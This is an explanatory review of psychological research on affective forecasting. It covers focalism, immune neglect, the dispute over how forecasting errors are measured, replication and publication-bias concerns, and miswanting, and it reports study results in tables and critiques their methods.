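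A large replication of a similar experiment did not find this effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with participants from 36 countries and territories. One finding came from a 1991 study in which Schwarz, Strack and a colleague asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole.

| Study | Participants | Correlation, relationship question first | Correlation, life question first |
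|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | .67 | .32 |
| Replication, all participants | 7,460 | .38 | .44 |
| Replication, participants who did this task first | 470 | .41 | .41 |

Across all participants, the difference was small and in the opposite direction from the original. Many had already completed other tasks, which might have interfered with the effect, so the fairest comparison is among the 470 who answered these questions first. For them, the order made no difference. A small effect could go undetected in a group of that size, but one as large as the original is very unlikely to.

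Klein and colleagues did not repeat the dating experiment, so they didn't directly test the jump from .12 to .66. But when Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined many studies of question order in a 2005 meta-analysis, they also found only a small average effect and no consistent pattern. The dating result is therefore weak evidence that a single question can greatly change how people judge their lives.

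The California study contains a similar failure. Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about how climate affects well-being, but this didn't change how the students judged their own lives. The researchers took this as a sign that people think little about climate when judging their lives. But it also counts against the idea that a mild prompt is enough to create the illusion. People may be more prone to it when they imagine a different life than when they judge their own, which they know in far more detail.

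### Things that keep demanding attention

Schkade and Kahneman end with a warning: "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." In a footnote, they add that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. The warning may not fit chronic pain and constant noise, because people who live with them may be unable to think about anything else.

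Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone's mood is 3 out of 10 when they notice a problem and 7 when they don't. If they notice it for a share p of the day, their average mood is 3p + 7(1 − p).

| Problem | Share of the day it has their attention | Average mood | Forecast by someone who imagines noticing it all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull view from the window | 5% | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Chronic pain | 60% | 4.6 | 3.0 |

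The forecast is too low by 3.8 points for the view but by only 1.6 for the pain. If the pain never let up, the forecast would be right. Someone who assumes they will get used to the pain and notice it only 20 per cent of the time would make the opposite mistake, predicting an average mood of 6.2, which is 1.6 points too high.

How much weight a factor deserves therefore depends on how much it will occupy people's attention. Researchers could measure this by asking people with chronic pain or noisy neighbours to list their thoughts, as Wilson and colleagues did with the football fans. This might miss some of the harm, because noise that ruins a person's sleep can spoil their mood the next day without their thinking about it.

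The diary exercise could mislead someone who is about to live with chronic pain. It works by reminding people of activities that will take their mind off an event, but pain can continue through a lecture or a dinner with friends and make it harder to enjoy. Wilson and colleagues doubt that the exercise would suit major events such as paralysis. In a better exercise for pain, people would imagine each activity with the pain still there.

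## Failing to foresee recovery (immune neglect)

People recover from bad events partly because other things take up their attention and partly because they come to see the event differently. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a woman who decides that her fiancé was never right for her after he takes back the engagement ring. They call the mental processes that lessen distress in this way the psychological immune system. Immune neglect is the failure to allow for those processes when predicting one's feelings.

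The term "psychological immune system" covers several processes that psychologists had studied separately. Rationalization is finding comforting reasons after the fact, as when a rejected applicant decides that the job would have been dull. Dissonance reduction comes from Leon Festinger's theory that conflicting beliefs are uncomfortable and that people relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Someone who has spent too much on a sofa may come to think it beautiful. In self-affirmation, described by Claude Steele, people restore their sense of worth by thinking about something else they value. A student who has failed an exam may remember that she is a good friend, which makes the failure less threatening but no less bad. Because the term is so broad, almost any recovery could count as evidence for a psychological immune system, so researchers need predictions that could turn out false.

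Gilbert and colleagues think these processes work only when people don't notice them. A man may convince himself that he never loved the wife who left him, until a friend reminds him of the 47 love sonnets he wrote her. An excuse stops comforting people once they recognise it as an excuse. They therefore rarely see themselves making one, although they easily spot it when a friend decides that standardised tests are biased just after getting a low score.

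Most people will admit that they make excuses too, but they don't apply this knowledge when they forecast how they will feel. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that applying it could make success less enjoyable as well as failure less painful. A job seeker who tells herself in advance that such jobs are easy to find has less to celebrate if she gets one. People may also learn the wrong lesson from a mistaken forecast. After a roller coaster ride that was less terrifying than they expected, they may conclude that they can cope with speed, not that they can cope with most things.

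### How immune neglect differs from focalism

If people recover partly by reinterpreting bad events, and don't foresee that they will, they should predict more distress than they later feel. But focalism would produce the same error, so the error alone can't show that people fail to foresee their own reinterpretation.

Unlike focalism, immune neglect should make people overestimate their reactions to bad events only. The larger errors about bad events in the breakup, tenure and election studies fit this prediction, but Gilbert and colleagues offer another possible reason for them. Because people seek out what they expect to enjoy and avoid what they expect to hurt, they have more chances to learn that they overestimate pleasure than that they overestimate pain.

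Wilson and Gilbert's later theory, in *Explaining Away* (2008), also weakens this prediction. They argue that people adapt to an event by explaining it, which shortens pleasure as well as distress. On this view, pleasure should last longer when people are unsure why something good happened. If people fail to foresee the effect of explanation, they should overestimate how long they will enjoy good events too.

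Immune neglect and focalism differ more clearly in what they predict for bad events that are easy to excuse and ones that aren't. People should recover faster from the first kind. If forecasters neglect their defences, they should predict the same distress for both kinds and so overestimate it more for events that are easy to excuse. Focalism gives no reason to expect this difference.

### Rejection by one judge or by three

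Gilbert and colleagues tested that prediction in their last three studies. They described the event in detail so that forecasters wouldn't imagine the wrong one, and mostly measured feelings within minutes of it so that little else could happen in between.

In Study 6, 91 female students applied for a $25 job giving opinions on products and advertisements. Each read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone, supposedly for business students in the next room. Some women believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions that seemed only modestly relevant. Others believed that three would decide, and would reject an applicant only if each independently judged her unfit. In this version, a note explained why each question mattered.

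About half the women predicted how they would feel right after a rejection and ten minutes later. Every woman then received a rejection letter and rated her happiness from 1 to 10 at those two times. The table shows changes from happiness on arrival for the 78 women whose data the researchers kept.

| Change in happiness | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Right after: forecast | −2.10 | −2.11 |
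| Right after: felt by women who had made forecasts | −0.40 | −0.68 |
| Right after: felt by women who had not | −0.35 | −1.00 |
| Ten minutes later: forecast | −1.90 | −2.00 |
| Ten minutes later: felt by women who had made forecasts | 0.00 | −1.26 |
| Ten minutes later: felt by women who had not | −0.10 | −0.84 |

The women expected to feel equally bad whether one judge or three rejected them. But among those who had made forecasts, the women rejected by one judge were back to their starting mood after ten minutes, while those rejected by three were still more than a point below it (p = .018). Making a forecast had no reliable effect on how the women later felt.

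The timing fits the theory less well. Gilbert and colleagues treated the first rating as a measure of distress before the defences could work, yet the forecasts were already too low by 1.70 points with one judge and 1.43 with three. Over the next ten minutes, the error grew by only 0.20 points with one judge. With three judges it shrank by 0.69, mainly because those women came to feel worse. So most of the error was there from the start, and much of the later difference between the groups came from worsening mood rather than recovery. The change in error over time also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .18).

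The defences may have worked within seconds, since the women knew before opening the letter who would judge them. But the women may also have overestimated how much losing a $25 job would hurt, an intensity bias unrelated to coping. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

### A personality test and a newspaper story

In Study 4, students read profiles of an ordinary, a good and an extraordinary personality. Some predicted how happy they would be five minutes after learning that either a computer program or two experienced clinicians had classified them as ordinary. Others actually received that result and learned about half a minute later who had supposedly classified them. They rated their happiness after five minutes alone.

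Gilbert and colleagues expected the source to matter only to students who had a high opinion of themselves, because the others would hardly mind being ordinary. Among students with a low opinion of themselves, all the averages fell between 4.50 and 4.83 on a 7-point scale. The table shows the averages for students with a high opinion of themselves, with the number of students in brackets.

| Happiness after the ordinary result | Computer | Clinicians |
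|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3.40 (5) | 4.36 (11) |
| Felt | 5.31 (13) | 3.80 (5) |

These students were happier when a computer had called them ordinary than when clinicians had, and the forecasters didn't foresee this. They underestimated their happiness by almost two points when the source was easy to dismiss, but not when it was hard to. This pattern fits immune neglect, but two of the four averages come from only five people. The test of whether the pattern differed between students with high and low opinions of themselves also fell just short of significance (p = .071).

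In Study 5, 143 women read about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. Gilbert and colleagues excluded men because the story had little effect on them in a pilot test. In one version, the baby's parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale, and the babysitter had forgotten to lock it and left him alone for an hour. In the other, the parents had bought a recommended brand, and the babysitter had locked it and left for two minutes. The researchers reasoned that people find an accident less disturbing when they can blame someone, because such an accident doesn't threaten their belief that the world is safe and fair.

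Forecasters read short summaries of both versions and predicted that either full story would raise their fear and worry by more than two points on a 9-point scale (2.21 with someone to blame and 2.42 without). Women who read a full story reported a rise of only 0.12 points when it gave them someone to blame and 1.34 when it didn't. A planned comparison of the two groups of readers just reached significance (p = .05), but the broader test of whether the versions affected forecasts and feelings differently did not (p = .25). Levine and colleagues reran this study in 2013 to see how much of the error comes from how researchers measure it.

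The two versions differed in more than blame. The baby whose carers were careless had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, and his parents lived in a trailer in Mississippi. The other baby was healthy and lived in northern Virginia with upper-middle-class parents. The readers were students at the University of Virginia, so they may have worried more about the healthy baby's story because it was closer to their own lives.

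### Choices that can't be reversed

People usually try to change what they dislike before they try to accept it. Someone bored by a first date won't arrange a second, but someone bored by a spouse may decide that a dull person can be kind. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) reasoned in *Decisions and Revisions* that people should therefore come to like a final choice better than one they can still reverse, but wouldn't foresee this.

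In one study, Harvard students learned to print their own photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, though only one wanted to, while others had to make a final choice. Students who made a final choice came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could swap did (p = .03). This difference seemed to persist after the chance to swap had passed, though by then it was only marginally significant. Students who only predicted their feelings expected no such difference.

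In the first experiment, students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second, in which 60 students chose an art poster and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, while those who could exchange it did not. Forecasters again expected no difference. The rankings measured liking only roughly, since 22 of the 60 students had chosen the poster they ranked lower of the two on offer. When Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the experiment to other students, 66 per cent preferred the one that let them change their minds, which suggests that people may want this option even though it makes them less satisfied.

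These experiments come closer to measuring reinterpretation than the rejection study does. A bad mood can fade by itself, but fading doesn't explain why people like a poster more when they have to keep it. The results show that people fail to foresee how they will come to value what they are stuck with. Because getting a free poster isn't a misfortune, they don't show that the same process helps people recover from serious distress.

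### Why mild harms can last longer

If only strong distress triggers the defences, a mild hurt could last longer than a severe one. Psychologists call this the region-beta paradox. As an analogy, suppose a woman walks to places up to 2 kilometres away at 5 kilometres an hour, but cycles to anything farther at 15. She needs 24 minutes to reach a shop 2 kilometres away, but only 16 to reach one 4 kilometres away, because she cycles the longer distance.

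The decay model shows how this could happen with feelings. In an invented example, a small hurt starts at 10 points and fades with a time constant τ of 8 days. A large hurt starts at 30 points but triggers the defences, which shorten τ to 2 days. A forecaster who neglects the defences assumes τ is 8 days for both.

| Days after the event | Small hurt | Large hurt | Forecast for the large hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
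| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

In *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad* (Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues, 2004), participants predicted that they would dislike someone who hurt them badly for longer than someone who hurt them slightly, but the opposite happened. They also expected to dislike someone who hurt them badly for longer than someone who hurt another person badly, and again the opposite happened. So a bystander may dislike an offender for longer than the victim does.

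This reversal is better evidence of an active process than an ordinary forecasting error is. If both feelings faded at the same rate, the stronger one would stay stronger. Distraction could explain the reversal only if people were more easily distracted from the larger hurt, which seems unlikely. But we can't tell from the reversal whether people excused the offender, forgave them, or did something else.

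### Expected and felt losses

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) argues that losses hurt less than people expect, because people find ways to minimise or rationalise them. In gambles, people predicted a larger emotional difference between losing and winning than they felt.

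If losses mainly seem bigger in advance, then forecasts are less likely to be less accurate for bad events simply because losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one. But this evidence comes from gambles, which are a poor stand-in for events like divorce. Kermer and colleagues also found that people overestimated how much they would dwell on their losses. This is an error about attention, so it resembles focalism more than a failure to foresee rationalization, and both errors may contribute to the same forecast.

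### Did anyone observe the coping?

In Studies 4 to 6, Gilbert and colleagues varied how easily people could explain an event away, but only inferred from how people felt whether they had done so. People could have felt better than they had predicted because feelings fade on their own, or because people generally imagine bad events too vividly. Neither explanation easily accounts for why their feelings depended on who had judged them.

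But ordinary reasoning could explain that difference. If three judges independently find an applicant unfit, that is better evidence than the verdict of one judge who asked poor questions. Two experienced clinicians' assessment of someone's personality may also be more accurate than a computer program's. People might feel worse after the more credible verdict simply because they believe it, without distorting anything to protect themselves. The forecasters would still have been wrong, but their mistake would be overlooking how convincing the verdict was rather than failing to foresee their defences.

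The election study came closer to observing reinterpretation because it recorded Richards supporters warming to Bush after his victory. Their average rating of him as a governor rose from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7. But the study included only 15 of these voters, too few to show reliably whether those who warmed to Bush most also felt best.

Gilbert and Ebert describe unpublished data from 2001 that address the process more directly. Researchers gave people negative personality feedback and recorded them thinking aloud. Those who believed the feedback was about them dismissed it and disparaged its source, while those who were pretending it was failed to imitate this reaction. To connect such thoughts to forecasting errors, researchers would need to record how each person copes and test whether those who cope well feel better than others but did not predict that they would.

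## How much of the error comes from the way it is measured

In most of the studies so far, researchers asked people how happy they would be in general after an event, and later asked how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many people misunderstand the forecasting question. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how she will feel about the defeat. When the researcher later asks how happy she is, she thinks of her whole week, including a good dinner and a visit from her sister. The two ratings will differ even if she predicted her feelings about the defeat perfectly.

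Misreading the question is different from focalism, although both make forecasts too extreme. A football fan who overlooks the rest of her week is still trying to predict her overall mood. If she thinks the question is only about how pleased she will be with the win, she isn't predicting her overall mood, so comparing her answer with that mood can't show that she is bad at forecasting it.

People can feel strongly about an event that hardly affects their general mood. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday feelings were about the same in both periods. But when asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

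### One election, two questions

Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had just beaten John McCain. On a scale from 1 to 9, half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about Obama's election. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

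One to three days after Obama won, the researchers asked a random half of the students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result.

| Supporters of | Later question | How they felt | Size of error (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | In general | Less happy than predicted | .48 |
| McCain | In general | Happier than predicted | 1.44 |
| Obama | About the result | Slightly happier than predicted | .17 |
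| McCain | About the result | About as predicted | .05 |

The forecasts were too extreme as predictions of general happiness, but roughly right as predictions of how students would feel about the result.

The correlation between forecasts and later reports was .30 for the general question and .89 for the specific one. The .89 overstates how well students knew their own feelings, because it pools 127 Obama supporters with 73 McCain supporters, and anyone could foresee that the Obama supporters would be happier about his victory.

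As a rough calculation, suppose the later reports had the same averages and spread as the forecasts. The difference between the two camps would then account for about 55 per cent of the variance, and the overall correlation would be about .55 even if nobody could foresee whether they would be happier than others in their own camp. For the overall correlation to reach .89, the correlation within each camp would have to be about .75 (.55 + .45 × .75 ≈ .89), which is still impressive but less extraordinary than .89.

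### What people thought the question meant

Levine and colleagues asked other students how they had understood the forecasting question. Of the 99 who had predicted how happy they would feel in general after their candidate won, 75 per cent said they thought it meant how happy they would feel when the result came to mind, and 25 per cent chose the intended meaning, how happy they would feel for most of the day. Those who misread the question predicted more happiness (7.74 against 7.04). The share who misread it may be somewhat too high, because the wrong answer repeated more words from the question than the right one did.

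If misreading the question makes forecasts too extreme, clarifying it should make them more accurate. The researchers tested this by asking 181 students who were waiting for an exam to predict how happy they would be in general during the week after they got their grade. About half first answered two extra questions, which asked how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students were then unlikely to think that the general question was about the grade again.

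Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. The table shows their average happiness on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Questions before the exam | Students | Forecast | General happiness later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question only | 72 | 4.42 | 6.36 | 1.94 |
| Two extra questions first | 68 | 5.40 | 6.03 | 0.63 |

The extra questions removed about two-thirds of the error. The students who answered them also closely predicted their feelings about a disappointing grade, forecasting 4.34 and later reporting 4.04.

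However, a further experiment gives reason to doubt that the extra questions worked mainly by correcting a misreading. Among 163 students, they reduced the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 per cent and raised predicted happiness after a low grade by 1.46 points. But a mediation analysis attributed only 0.14 points of that rise to the change in how students read the question. The true figure may be larger, since a choice between two readings is a crude measure of what someone was thinking. Still, the extra questions probably helped in another way too. A student who has to consider whether a grade will affect her overall mood may realise that it won't affect it much, which would improve the forecast itself.

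Levine and a colleague also repeated the space accident experiment that Wilson and colleagues had used to test the diary exercise. Among people who completed the diary, 68 per cent read the general question correctly, compared with 56 per cent of those who did not. People who misread the question made more extreme forecasts, as did people who expected to think a lot about the accident, and each association held after adjustment for the other. This suggests that misreading is a separate source of error from focalism. The two are not fully independent, however, because the diary was designed to reduce focalism and also changed how people read the question.

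### Comparing 84 studies

Levine and colleagues tested whether the question mattered elsewhere using their meta-analysis of 84 studies, which had 9,870 participants and an average error of .55. They grouped the results by whether the later question mentioned the event and whether people answered it immediately.

| Later question | When people answered it | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
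| General | After a delay | .80 | .65 to .95 |
| General | Immediately | .16 | −.03 to .36 |
| Specific | After a delay | .37 | −.04 to .78 |
| Specific | Immediately | −.01 | −.28 to .26 |

Only the error for general questions asked after a delay was significantly different from zero. Levine and colleagues concluded that people predict fairly accurately how they will feel while thinking about an event, even after a delay.

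The average error of .37 for specific questions after a delay doesn't show that people are accurate. It comes from only seven studies, so it may be non-significant just because the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval includes zero, but it also includes .78, almost as large as the average error for general questions. Five of the seven studies found substantial overestimates, between .58 and .80, and the other two found underestimates.

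Wilson and Gilbert rejected the meta-analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. For example, if half the participants in a study do an exercise that makes their forecasts less extreme, combining them with the other half makes the ordinary error look smaller.

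When Wilson and Gilbert left out conditions designed to lessen the bias, the error for specific questions asked after a delay rose from .37 to .53 and became clearly significant (p = .004). They also recoded several studies in which people were asked a specific question immediately, which raised the average error for those studies from −.01 to .50, or to .35 without the most disputed ones.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without applying the same rules to the rest. In one disputed study, students had overestimated both the good and the bad feelings they would have about a spring break holiday. Levine and colleagues had recorded an error of zero, presumably because they treated the holiday as a good event and the two errors cancelled out. Wilson and Gilbert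 counted both as overestimates. Their coding better describes what the students got wrong, but it is inconsistent to use it for the holiday and not for other events that cause mixed feelings.

The reply also showed that general questions asked after a delay still produced the largest errors when the researchers adopted Wilson and Gilbert's changes, so the kind of question seems to matter. But the errors for other questions were no longer close to zero, and the meta-analysis can't establish how large they are.

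### How quickly a sad story fades

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an immediate report. Levine and colleagues classed even a few intervening questions as a delay, so they counted the rejection study by Gilbert and colleagues as delayed, although the women first rated their happiness moments after reading the letter. Wilson and Gilbert objected that people in such studies are obviously still thinking about the event.

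Levine and colleagues ran a new version of the newspaper-story study to test the effect of short delays. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Three other groups read the article and rated their feelings on a 9-point scale.

| Group | People | How bad they felt | Difference from forecast (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
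| Forecasters | 94 | 4.92 (predicted) | |
| Reported immediately | 93 | 4.33 | .29 |
| Answered questions about the article's style and interest first | 92 | 3.41 | .74 |
| Watched a neutral two-minute video first | 86 | 2.93 | 1.06 |

In the original study, the women had also answered questions about the story before rating their feelings. The new results suggest that much of the error came from this short interruption.

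But people may have slightly overestimated even their first reaction. Levine and colleagues found no significant error in the immediate reports (p = .16) after correcting for the number of comparisons between groups. Without that correction, the difference would have been significant at the usual threshold.

The larger errors may also be real, not just artefacts of the procedure. Someone whose distress fades within two minutes really does feel better by then, and if she expected it to last longer, she was mistaken. But a forecast of how bad she will feel "after reading" doesn't specify which moment she had in mind.

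### Errors that misreading can't explain

The German panel survey provides a stronger test, because its question about future life satisfaction didn't mention any event. Widows and widowers had no reason to think it was about their bereavement, yet they foresaw only about half of their recovery. So people overestimate how long some events will affect their general well-being even when nothing in the question draws attention to the event.

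Researchers also find evidence of error when they do ask about the event itself. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to choose a good or bad event that was almost certain to happen in four weeks, such as buying a home or having dinner at a mother-in-law's house. Participants predicted how they would feel about it shortly afterwards, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). The researchers telephoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt.

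Christophe and Hansenne report that people underestimated their feelings about both good and bad events, especially the bad ones. "Underestimated" is confusing here because higher numbers on their scale meant better feelings. People felt better than they had predicted about bad events, which is the usual impact bias, and also about good events, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) tested which aspects of their feelings people can predict. They studied 643 students who received an exam grade and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the strength of their feelings about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood. Their overestimate of the effect on mood grew as time passed. This fits the earlier distinction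 between strength and duration. For example, someone may correctly predict how much a defeat will hurt when she thinks about it, but overestimate how often she will think about it a month later.

Sometimes a person only needs to know how strong a feeling will be. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who have lost a child may, years later, feel extreme distress only when they think about the death. Their general mood may be almost back to normal, but that is no reason to take fewer precautions with their other children. But someone deciding whether a higher salary is worth a move needs to know how happy she will be on an ordinary day. She may make the wrong choice if she knows only how pleased she will be when she thinks about the salary.

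### Forecasts after September 11

Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, studied the same kind of specific forecast over much longer periods. Within days of the attacks, Americans rated their sadness, fear and anger about them from 1 to 5 and predicted those feelings for a year later. They rated their feelings again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. In 2002 they also made new forecasts for two years ahead, and in 2004 for seven years ahead.

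Averaged over all three periods, the forecasts differed from later feelings by only 0.01 points. The one-year forecasts were 0.13 points too low and the seven-year forecasts 0.16 points too high. People also foresaw that their emotions would change at different rates. In 2001 they felt about as much fear as anger, but they predicted that a year later their anger would be 0.50 points higher than their fear, and the actual difference was 0.52 points.

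The forecasts also ranked people well. When asked how they would feel in seven years, people who predicted one point more negative feeling than others later reported about 0.84 points more.

These people had an advantage over most forecasters because the event had already happened and they knew how it felt. The German widows had the same advantage but still made large errors in predicting their life satisfaction. The contrast supports Levine and colleagues' distinction between feelings about an event and feelings in general, though the events and the people also differed.

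The September 11 sample was also unusual. Of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey, the researchers could link only 202 to responses on all four. Those 202 resembled the people who answered only the first survey in age, politics and other background, but people who kept answering long, unpaid surveys for ten years may have had more stable feelings about the attacks.

### Tomorrow, next week and unpleasant events

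Moeck and colleagues concluded in 2026 that people forecast their feelings reasonably accurately in everyday life, with small absolute errors. This fits most of their results, but not the forecasts for a whole week. The weekly forecasts of negative feeling averaged 39.7 out of 100, which was 16 points, or about two-thirds, higher than the momentary reports. The standardised difference (d, which is similar to g) was .89 when the forecasts were compared with the momentary reports, and .31 when they were compared with what people recalled at the end of the week.

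Moeck and colleagues judged the size of errors partly by the length of the scale. For their second study, they defined a small error as less than 5 per cent of the scale, so the typical error of 16 points out of 100 was not small. It was also slightly larger than the typical difference between people, whose average momentary negative feeling had a standard deviation of about 15 points.

The weekly question didn't mention an event, so people can't have mistaken it for a question about one. But the time span seemed to affect their answers, since the same people's forecasts for the next day averaged only 29.5 points. When they imagined a whole week, they may have thought mainly of the worst moments, although the study can't show this.

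Their second study did ask about particular events. Every morning for two weeks, 69 Stanford students and alumni named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. They expected 0.16 points more negative feeling and 0.15 points less positive feeling than they later reported.

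These errors are small on a 5-point scale, but the events were mild. Participants reported an average negative feeling of 1.71, only 0.71 points above the lowest possible answer. An overestimate of 0.16 is more than a fifth of that 0.71. The true error may have been larger, because people first had to say whether the event had gone as they expected, which may have reminded them of their forecast.

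The size of the error also depended on the emotion. People overestimated their boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as they overestimated their negative feelings overall, but showed no reliable error for sadness or disgust. Averaging several emotions can therefore hide errors. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) gives the example of runners who overestimated how nervous and frustrated a race would make them and underestimated their confidence and pride. The same runners made no significant error when they predicted simply how good or bad they would feel.

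Patel and Urry found that most recent studies ask about separate emotions but combine the answers before analysing them. Few examine calm feelings such as contentment. Their review doesn't show whether people predict separate emotions better than overall feeling, because few studies have compared the two.

Even when the average error disappears, people may still be poor at predicting their own feelings. In the exam study by Levine and colleagues, students' forecasts of how they would feel about their grade were almost exactly right on average, but the correlation between forecasts and later feelings was only .31. One reason may be that students made a single forecast for any grade "lower than expected", which could be anything from a slightly lower mark to a fail.

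Mathieu and Gosling found a similar average correlation, .28. In the Association for Psychological Science's account of that analysis, Gosling says people are "not as hopeless" as the literature suggests. That is fair, but at that correlation forecasts account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how people later feel.

### Replications and missing studies

Some of the best-known findings come from very small groups, such as the seven professors who had recently been denied tenure and the 25 voters in the Texas election study. The best check on them would be a registered replication, in which researchers publish their methods and planned analysis in advance and then repeat the original procedure as closely as possible.

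The exam and election studies by Lench and colleagues are much larger, and the researchers posted their hypotheses before collecting data. But they were testing a new model rather than repeating the 1998 studies, and their team included two of the scientists who had challenged the original findings. Moeck and colleagues are more independent. They registered their analyses after the data had been collected but before the lead author had looked at the data, which offers some protection against choosing an analysis for its results.

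The new versions of the newspaper-story and space accident experiments follow the originals more closely. In the newspaper study, the error was again substantial when people answered other questions before reporting their feelings. The diary exercise again made forecasts about the space accident less extreme, but the effect was small (g = .24). Since the accident was imaginary, the experiment couldn't test whether the diary made forecasts more accurate.

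A meta-analysis of published work will also overestimate the average error if journals prefer studies that find large errors. Levine and colleagues searched for published articles, so they could have missed unpublished studies that found no error. They ran several tests for this publication bias and found no sign of it, but such tests can easily miss it.

One test for publication bias was a funnel plot, which compares each study's size with the size of its effect. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot should look lopsided. The researchers judged theirs to be symmetrical. But if most studies are similarly small, publication bias can inflate their effects by a similar amount without making the plot lopsided. With 20 people in each of two groups, for example, a result has to reach a g of about .64 to be statistically significant. If only significant results were published,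 even a true error of .30 would look more than twice as large.

Another test estimated that 719 missing studies with no effect would be needed to make the overall result non-significant. This number is reassuring only if the missing studies average zero, because fewer would be needed if some had found underestimates. The test also shows only whether any average error would remain, not whether it would be as large as .55.

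The researchers also used trim-and-fill, which estimates missing results from gaps in the funnel plot and adds them to the average. It left their estimate unchanged. But the method works poorly when the true effect varies greatly between studies, as it seems to here. It also assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest effects, whereas journals may select for statistical significance instead. A selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, would be a better check.

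Publication bias could have made the average error of .55 too large. It is less likely to explain the difference between general and specific questions in the 2008 election study, because Levine and colleagues assigned the questions at random and reported the results for both.

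## Wanting what one will not like (miswanting)

Forecasting errors matter most when people act on them. Someone who overestimates how happy a larger house will make her may take on a bigger mortgage to get it. In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2000) describe wanting as a prediction of liking. A person who wants a doughnut, for example, expects to feel better after eating it. Because these predictions can be wrong, people can miswant, either by wanting something they will not like or by not wanting something they would like.

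### Three sources of miswanting

People sometimes imagine the wrong event. In one of the essay's examples, a woman invites her husband to a party. He pictures waiters in black tie and a bored harpist, and says he would rather stay at home. She takes him anyway, and he loves the party, which has cheap beer and hula hoops. "A party" could mean anything from a birthday to a wake, and he had reacted only to the kind he pictured.

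People can also know exactly what they will get and still be wrong about how much they will like it. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein asked people to choose in advance which snack they would eat on each of three Mondays. People tended to include their second favourite for variety, and were disappointed when the day came to eat it. They might well tire of their favourite if they ate it with every meal, but not if they ate it once a week. Thinking harder doesn't always help. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and other researchers let students choose between a reproduction of an impressionist painting and a poster of a cat with a funny caption. Students who first had to think about why they liked or disliked each picture were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers phoned them later.

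People can mistake a present feeling for a reaction to the event they are imagining. A man who has just heard that his uncle has recovered from an illness may feel excited when he thinks about the circus, and buy expensive tickets. By the day of the show, his excitement about the news has faded and he finds the circus boring.

Gilbert and Wilson describe an experiment in which students made two of these mistakes. The students predicted how much they would enjoy a bite of spaghetti the next morning or evening. When the experimenters distracted them, the hungriest students expected to enjoy it most, whatever the time of day. When they had time to think, their hunger made no difference, but they expected to enjoy spaghetti more in the evening. When they ate it, neither their hunger the day before nor the time of day measurably affected how much they enjoyed it. A single bite is a weak test,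 though, because students who enjoyed one bite of spaghetti in the morning might not have enjoyed a whole plate.

### Other reasons for regretting a choice

A smoker who lights a cigarette knowing he will regret it shows weakness of will. He has predicted his feelings correctly but acted against the prediction.

A woman who buys a car with a hidden fault lacks a fact about the car, and a mechanic's report would have changed her mind. The people who chose tortilla chips for the third Monday weren't missing any such fact. The distinction is less clear when someone imagines the wrong event. The man who wanted to avoid the party didn't know about the hula hoops, but he could have asked what sort of party it was, and he felt sure of his reaction without asking.

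People's values can also change. Someone may go into advertising at 22 for the money, enjoy it for ten years as she expected, and then come to think the work is worthless because she now judges it by a different standard. She made a forecasting error only if she had assumed that she would always care as much about money as she did at 22.

### When an error changes the choice

A forecasting error does not always lead to a bad choice. Suppose a man is choosing between two evening classes and predicts how much he will enjoy each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows two possible outcomes.

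| Class | Forecast | Felt, case 1 | Felt, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pottery | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Spanish | 60 | 50 | 60 |

He chooses pottery. In case 1 he has overestimated both classes, but pottery is still the better choice. In case 2 he is wrong only about pottery, and he would have been happier learning Spanish.

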